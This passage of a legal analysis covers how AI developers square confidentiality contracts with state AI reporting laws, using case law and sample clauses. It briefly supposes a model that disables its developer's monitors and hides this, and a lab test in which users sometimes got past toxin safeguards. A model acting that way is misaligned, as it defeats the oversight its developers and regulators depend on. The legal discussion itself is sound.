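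Their legal status would matter if a test revealed a reportable incident. Suppose government testers are checking how well an unreleased model writes code, and they discover that it has been disabling the developer's monitors and hiding this from the developer. They tell the developer, which has agreed to keep all test results confidential. If the event is a critical safety incident, the answer depends on the source of the secrecy:

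| Why the result is secret | Must the developer report it to the states? |
|---|---|
| A memorandum that creates no legal obligations | Yes, to all three |
| A contract between the developer and the federal agency | Probably to New York and Illinois; California's law yields where there is a strict conflict |
| Federal law on classified information | Not the classified facts, unless the agency permits it |

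Publication is less of a problem because all three state laws allow redactions for national security. The 30-day review does not conflict with these laws either, since none requires a developer to release a model by a certain date.

Because the testing is voluntary, a developer also needs its partners' permission before it shares their secrets, such as the biotechnology company's toxin method, with the center.

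### When the promise itself may be illegal

Competitors that make a safety promise together risk violating the Sherman Act, a federal antitrust law banning agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development.

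Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace most of the coordination to September 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day calling for industrywide cooperation on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

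The plaintiffs first have to prove that the companies agreed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behavior by competitors is not enough without facts that suggest an agreement. The plaintiffs can point to more direct evidence, the executives' public endorsement of a rival's proposal. The companies can answer that agreeing with an essay is different from accepting a particular limit on training or a release date. Sam Altman's reply supports either side. In the Los Angeles Times version of the report, he says OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption "to begin the work", which could mean joint work or OpenAI's own.

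The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This is weaker evidence because antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation.

A good motive would not be a complete defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided that competition serves the public, and only Congress could make an exception. AI companies would do better to show that a joint standard helps customers compare products or makes a market possible.

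The White House Accord carries some antitrust risk too, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The President's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or approval of a price-fixing scheme did not give the oil companies immunity without authorization from Congress. The signatories could probably share methods for detecting a model that evades its monitors, but agreeing on when each company may release its next model would be far riskier.

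A developer could write an illegal promise into a framework that state law requires it to follow. Suppose the framework says the developer will not train a larger model until three named rivals consent. SB 53 would normally require the developer to keep that promise, but if the promise came from an illegal agreement, federal antitrust law would override the state duty. The developer should then remove the promise and publish the change with a justification.

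### Federal proposals and state law

The Trump administration has opposed some state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* describes a December 2025 order that created a task force to challenge state laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would need a basis in a federal statute.

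Congress could act more directly. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years unless Congress renewed the suspension. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that three newer proposals, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would not override stronger state laws. Congress has enacted none of these proposals.

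A suspension would change the outcome of some contract disputes. If Congress suspended the state reporting duties without replacing them, the chemical manufacturer could again enforce much of its ten-day silence clause, because the developer could no longer argue that those laws required a report. The developer would still have a strong public-policy argument for warning the police about an immediate danger to the town.

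## How developers can meet both sets of obligations

The chemical manufacturer's ten-day silence clause and the biotechnology company's consent clause cause trouble because neither makes an exception for disclosures that the law requires. A developer can often negotiate such an exception before it signs, while the partner still wants the deal. The exception needs careful wording, because many cover only subpoenas, court orders and similar demands. An exception that narrow may not cover the risk summaries that SB 53 requires a developer to publish when it releases a model, because the developer must publish them without receiving a demand.

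### Why an exception for court orders is too narrow

Martin Marietta and Vulcan, the two largest American producers of crushed stone and similar building materials, signed confidentiality agreements in 2010 while they discussed a friendly merger. The talks failed, and in December 2011 Martin made a hostile offer to Vulcan's shareholders. Securities rules require a company making such an offer to disclose past negotiations, so Martin published an account of the talks that included confidential information from Vulcan.

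The main agreement in *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Company* (Justice Jacobs, 2012) allowed a party to disclose the other's information if it received a "subpoena, civil investigative demand or other similar process", its lawyers advised that the law required disclosure, and it notified the other side first. Martin argued that the securities rules legally required its disclosures, so it needed neither a demand nor notice. The Delaware Supreme Court assumed that the rules did require publication, but held that Martin had still broken the agreement because nobody had demanded the information. The court upheld an order that stopped the takeover bid for four months.

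According to Potter Anderson's *Martin Marietta Materials, Inc. v. Vulcan Materials Co*, Vulcan argued in the trial court that Martin could not voluntarily trigger a disclosure duty and then rely on it. The judge found the contract's wording ambiguous but accepted Vulcan's reading after studying how the parties had negotiated it. Morgan Lewis' *Why Draft a Standstill Provision When Between Is Enough* explains that "legally required" therefore meant a court order or other outside demand, not general compliance with the law.

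A developer that releases a model is in much the same position as Martin, because its own choice to release triggers the duty to publish. If its contract contains an exception like Martin's, the partner can argue that the exception does not apply.

The case does not settle that argument for every contract, because it depended on the wording of one agreement under Delaware law and Martin did not appeal on public policy grounds. The case would also be less useful to a partner trying to block an incident report, because a developer does not choose to have an incident. But a developer with a narrow exception may have to persuade a court not to enforce the contract, while one with a broad exception can rely on the contract's terms.

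### Terms to agree before signing

A broader exception could read:

> A party may disclose confidential information to the extent that it reasonably believes, on legal advice, that any law or regulation, whenever adopted, requires disclosure, whether or not anyone has demanded it. This includes publishing the information, reporting it to public authorities and giving a legally required auditor access to it, even if the party's own decision triggers the duty to disclose. The party must give prior notice where lawful and practicable, but need not miss a legal deadline to do so.

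| Phrase | What it does | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| "to the extent that" | Allows only the facts that the law requires | The developer cannot add optional details |
| "reasonably believes, on legal advice" | Protects a developer that misreads an unclear law, for example by naming a data supplier to be safe | A partner may resist it, and the developer needs a real legal opinion |
| "any law or regulation ... whenever adopted" | Covers new statutes and rules | Does not cover voluntary commitments |
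| "whether or not anyone has demanded it" | Avoids the problem in *Martin Marietta* | Does not cover a request that the developer is free to decline |
| "publication, reports ... and access for a legally required auditor" | Prevents an argument that the exception covers only courts or officials | Does not cover an evaluator that the developer hires voluntarily |
| "even if the party's own decision triggers the duty" | Covers a decision to release a model | The partner may want a minimum notice period before each release |
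| "prior notice where lawful and practicable" | Gives the partner time to object or suggest redactions | In an emergency, notice may have to come after the report |
| "need not miss a legal deadline" | Stops the notice period from becoming a veto | Does not help with deadlines that the developer sets for itself |

The first phrase also restricts what the developer can say later. The law firm Benesch notes that, under the trial court's ruling, even if Martin's disclosure had been permitted, Martin could have repeated the information only if the law required that too. A developer that has published a partner's test result in its transparency report should therefore check the contract before putting the same result in an advertisement.

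**Changes in the law.** The exception covers disclosure, but a new law may require other things that a contract forbids, such as keeping records that the developer has promised to destroy. A separate term can deal with these:

> If a new law requires a party to do something this agreement forbids, that party may comply for as long as the requirement is in force. The parties shall negotiate any other necessary changes within 30 days.

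The first sentence applies automatically, so the developer can comply without first getting the partner's agreement. The words "for as long as" restore the original promise if Congress suspends the state laws. The second sentence is for negotiating matters such as who pays to store the records. The contract should also set out what happens if negotiations fail, for instance by letting either side leave on 60 days' notice.

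**Suppliers.** A developer's suppliers may hold facts that it has to report, and they may have secrecy agreements of their own. A supply contract could say:

> The supplier shall tell the developer about any suspected critical safety incident within 12 hours. It shall obtain from its subcontractors the permissions needed for the disclosures this agreement permits.

The word "suspected" means the supplier cannot wait until it is certain. The 12-hour limit matters because the 72-hour period in New York and Illinois may already be running. If a contractor monitors the model on the developer's behalf, a court might treat the contractor's knowledge as the developer's own. The second sentence covers a laboratory that has hired a university under a stricter secrecy agreement. The laboratory cannot consent for the university, so it must get the university's permission before the work starts. If it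 doesn't, the developer may have a claim against the laboratory, but the university is still not bound.

European law already requires similar terms in other industries. Under Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a client must impose the same data protection duties on its subcontractors. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm's contracts for technology services that support critical functions must let the firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator inspect the supplier.

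An AI developer could ask its partners for similar rights before the Illinois audits begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to write access and security rules into auditor agreements well in advance and suggests adapting the rules they already use for model weights or outside testing. A partner may be more willing to agree if it knows the auditor will read its data on site and take no copies. The developer can also point out that the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly exempts an auditor's notes and working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them.

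**Internal policies.** Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, warn that developers may need to revise their personnel policies, confidentiality agreements and employment contracts to comply with SB 53's whistleblower rules. A policy could include these sentences:

> Nothing in this policy prohibits or delays a disclosure that the law requires or protects. Employees do not need approval to make a protected disclosure.

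"Requires" covers the company's own reports, and "protects" covers reports by workers. The second sentence resembles one that KBR, the engineering company fined by the SEC, added to its form for internal investigations. In it, KBR told employees that they did not need the legal department's permission to report possible violations to the government.

A policy exception for disclosures required by law does little if the company's procedures still contradict it. A developer that requires its general counsel to sign every incident report should also name deputies who can sign when the general counsel is unavailable. Developers should put the exception next to the confidentiality rule, because an employee who reads only the rule may never find an exception 40 pages later.

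### Steps when a conflict arises

Better drafting will not help with contracts a developer has already signed. If it discovers a conflict, it can work through the following steps, though in an emergency it should make the urgent disclosure first.

1. **Identify the exact fact that the law requires.** Copy out the statutory wording and compare it with the contract's definition of confidential information. An incident report, for example, may not need the customer's name.
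2. **Choose the narrowest lawful audience.** Charnock and colleagues, writing about models that developers use internally, recommend high-level summaries for the public and fuller details for regulators or trusted outsiders, sent through the secure channels that auditors already use. They also suggest giving some sensitive information to regulators first and publishing it after a short delay. A developer can do this only where the statute leaves the audience and timing open. A confidential filing cannot replace a report that SB 53 requires it to publish at release.
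3. **Notify the partner if the law allows.** The GDPR offers a model here as well. A company that has to depart from its client's instructions because of a legal requirement must tell the client beforehand, unless that law forbids it on important public interest grounds. None of the three state AI laws forbids a developer to tell a partner about a report, but a court order or secrecy law might.
4. **Ask for consent, and set a date before the statutory deadline.** The developer should finish the report while it waits. It should not treat silence as consent unless the contract says so.
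5. **Redact only on a ground that the statute lists, and record the reason.** The law firm ZwillGen warns that excessive redaction may undercut the purpose of a disclosure. A dated note written by the person who made the decision is better evidence of good faith than an explanation composed after the Attorney General calls. It does not make an unjustified redaction lawful.
6. **Ask a regulator or court if there is still doubt and enough time.** None of the three laws sets up a procedure for advance rulings, and a regulator's informal opinion would not bind the partner.

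Going to court is also slow. Martin sued for a ruling on its confidentiality agreement the day it launched its bid, and the decision took almost five months even though the court expedited the case. A developer with a 72-hour deadline should therefore report on time and argue about the contract afterward.

A formal demand from a regulator can sometimes help a developer whose contract contains only a narrow exception to confidentiality. If the Attorney General subpoenas a test result, an exception for subpoenas would let the developer give the result to the Attorney General but not publish it. Some contracts withhold the exception from a party that prompted the demand, as Hixon's agreement in *Cariveau* did, so the developer should read the clause before asking for a subpoena.

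### A 30-day veto and a release in ten days

Suppose a large frontier developer plans to release a model in California and New York on Thursday, June 17, 2027. On Monday, June 7, its lawyers notice a problem in the draft transparency report, which relies on a laboratory's confidential test of whether users could bypass the model's safeguards and get instructions for making a toxin. The safeguards failed in 2 of 60 attempts. The developer fixed the weakness and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

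For 30 days after receiving a draft, the laboratory can block any publication that draws on its test under the contract. If the developer sends the draft on June 7, the laboratory can block publication until July 7, 20 days after the planned release. The contract has no exception for disclosures required by law.

The developer has to disclose that an outside laboratory tested the safeguards and that they sometimes failed. California's and New York's laws also require a summary of other steps taken under the developer's framework, which probably include correcting the weakness. The developer does not have to publish the laboratory's name, its protocol or the prompts that defeated the safeguards. If the developer hired another laboratory to repeat the test, it would still have to summarize the original assessment.

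**The audience.** The summary has to be public, so the developer can only keep it short. It might write:

> An outside laboratory tested the model's safeguards against requests for help making a toxin. The safeguards failed in a small number of attempts. We then corrected the weakness the test revealed.

**Notice and consent.** The developer sends these sentences to the laboratory on June 7, explains which legal requirement each one meets, and asks for an answer by June 14. The laboratory may well agree, because the sentences do not reveal its name or method. If it refuses, the developer has four options.

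| Option | Exposure to the states | Exposure to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release until July 7 | None | None, though waiting customers may have claims |
| Publish the short summary without naming the laboratory | None, if it is complete and accurate | Claim for breach; the developer has a reasonable but uncertain defense |
| Redact the test result | Up to $1 million for a first violation in each state, and possibly more for a misleading report | Low |
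| Publish the full, named results over the objection | None | Highest, because the law does not require the name or the details |

**Delaying the release** is the only option that clearly satisfies both laws and the contract. During the delay, the developer can still give the model to outside testers, because this does not count as deployment. A delay could seriously hurt the developer if it has promised the model to customers or if a rival is about to release one. It could also harm the public, for example if the new model fixes a dangerous flaw in the one it replaces.

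**Leaving out the laboratory's name** reduces the harm to the laboratory but may not avoid a breach. Martin's agreement with Vulcan covered documents that "contain, reflect, are based upon or are generated from" the other company's information. Under a similar definition, the developer's own three-sentence summary is confidential. Readers may also guess the name if only two or three laboratories run this kind of test.

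If the laboratory sued, the developer would rely on public policy. The laboratory's strong answer would be that the developer could have obeyed both the law and the contract by waiting only 20 days. The developer's argument would be much better if the veto were permanent.

**Redaction** can protect the protocol and the successful prompts but not the result, because a contract alone does not justify redacting it. A report that described the safeguards as tested but redacted the failures could also mislead readers.

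**Publishing over the objection** risks more than damages, because the laboratory could ask a court to block the model's release, as Vulcan did with Martin's bid. A court could enforce the veto this way without ordering the developer to break the law, since the developer owes no report for a model it has not released. The order against Martin lasted four months, roughly the time between the launch of its bid and the end of the main confidentiality agreement. By the same reasoning, a court might block the release until July 7, leaving the developer with legal fees and the same delay.

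The contract may make such an order easier to get. Martin and Vulcan had agreed that money would not be a sufficient remedy for a breach, and Justice Jacobs explained that Delaware courts accept such a term as enough to establish irreparable harm, which a party normally has to prove. Courts elsewhere may give the term less weight. Before signing a contract with such a term, a developer should try to exclude legally required disclosures from it.

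The developer should therefore ask for consent to the short summary at once and release on June 17 if consent is given. Otherwise it should normally wait until July 7. If waiting would be very damaging, it can publish the minimum without the laboratory's name, but its directors should understand that they are taking a legal risk. The developer should never publish the full results without permission, because the extra details increase its liability without helping it comply.

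If its contract had included the broader exception, the developer could have given notice on June 7, considered the laboratory's comments and published the short summary on June 17.

### What regulators could add

Regulators could save companies much of this work by publishing standard clauses. The GDPR lets the European Commission adopt them for contracts between companies and their data processors. The Commission has also issued standard clauses for sending personal data outside the EU. These clauses prevail over conflicting terms in related agreements between the parties. If a government demands the data, the clauses require the recipient to notify the sender where possible, check whether the demand is lawful and disclose only the minimum. A standard clause for AI contracts could adapt these steps to disclosures that a statute requires even when no government has asked for them.

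New York's regulator is in the best position to start. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets it adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed" (section 1429), which probably allows it to recommend a clause. It is much less clear that it could void private contracts that omit the clause, so if it wanted that power, it would do better to ask the legislature. It could do so in its yearly reports, which begin in 2028 and must include any recommended updates to the law. Illinois's emergency management agency has the same reporting duty from 2029.

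SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no similar general power to make rules, but the state can publish guidance. Kumayama and colleagues point to a January 2025 legal advisory in which the Attorney General's office explained how existing California laws apply to AI. In a similar advisory, the state could give examples of acceptable redaction notes and clarify whether a transparency report has to name outside evaluators. The advisory would not bind a court, but a developer could show it to a partner that insists the law requires less.

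Regulators could also answer questions from individual companies. SEC staff sometimes issue "no-action letters", in which they state that they would not recommend enforcement if a company carried out a plan it had described. A state AI regulator could offer something similar for transparency reports and aim to reply within five working days. The letter would protect the developer only from the state, and the laboratory could still sue over its contract.
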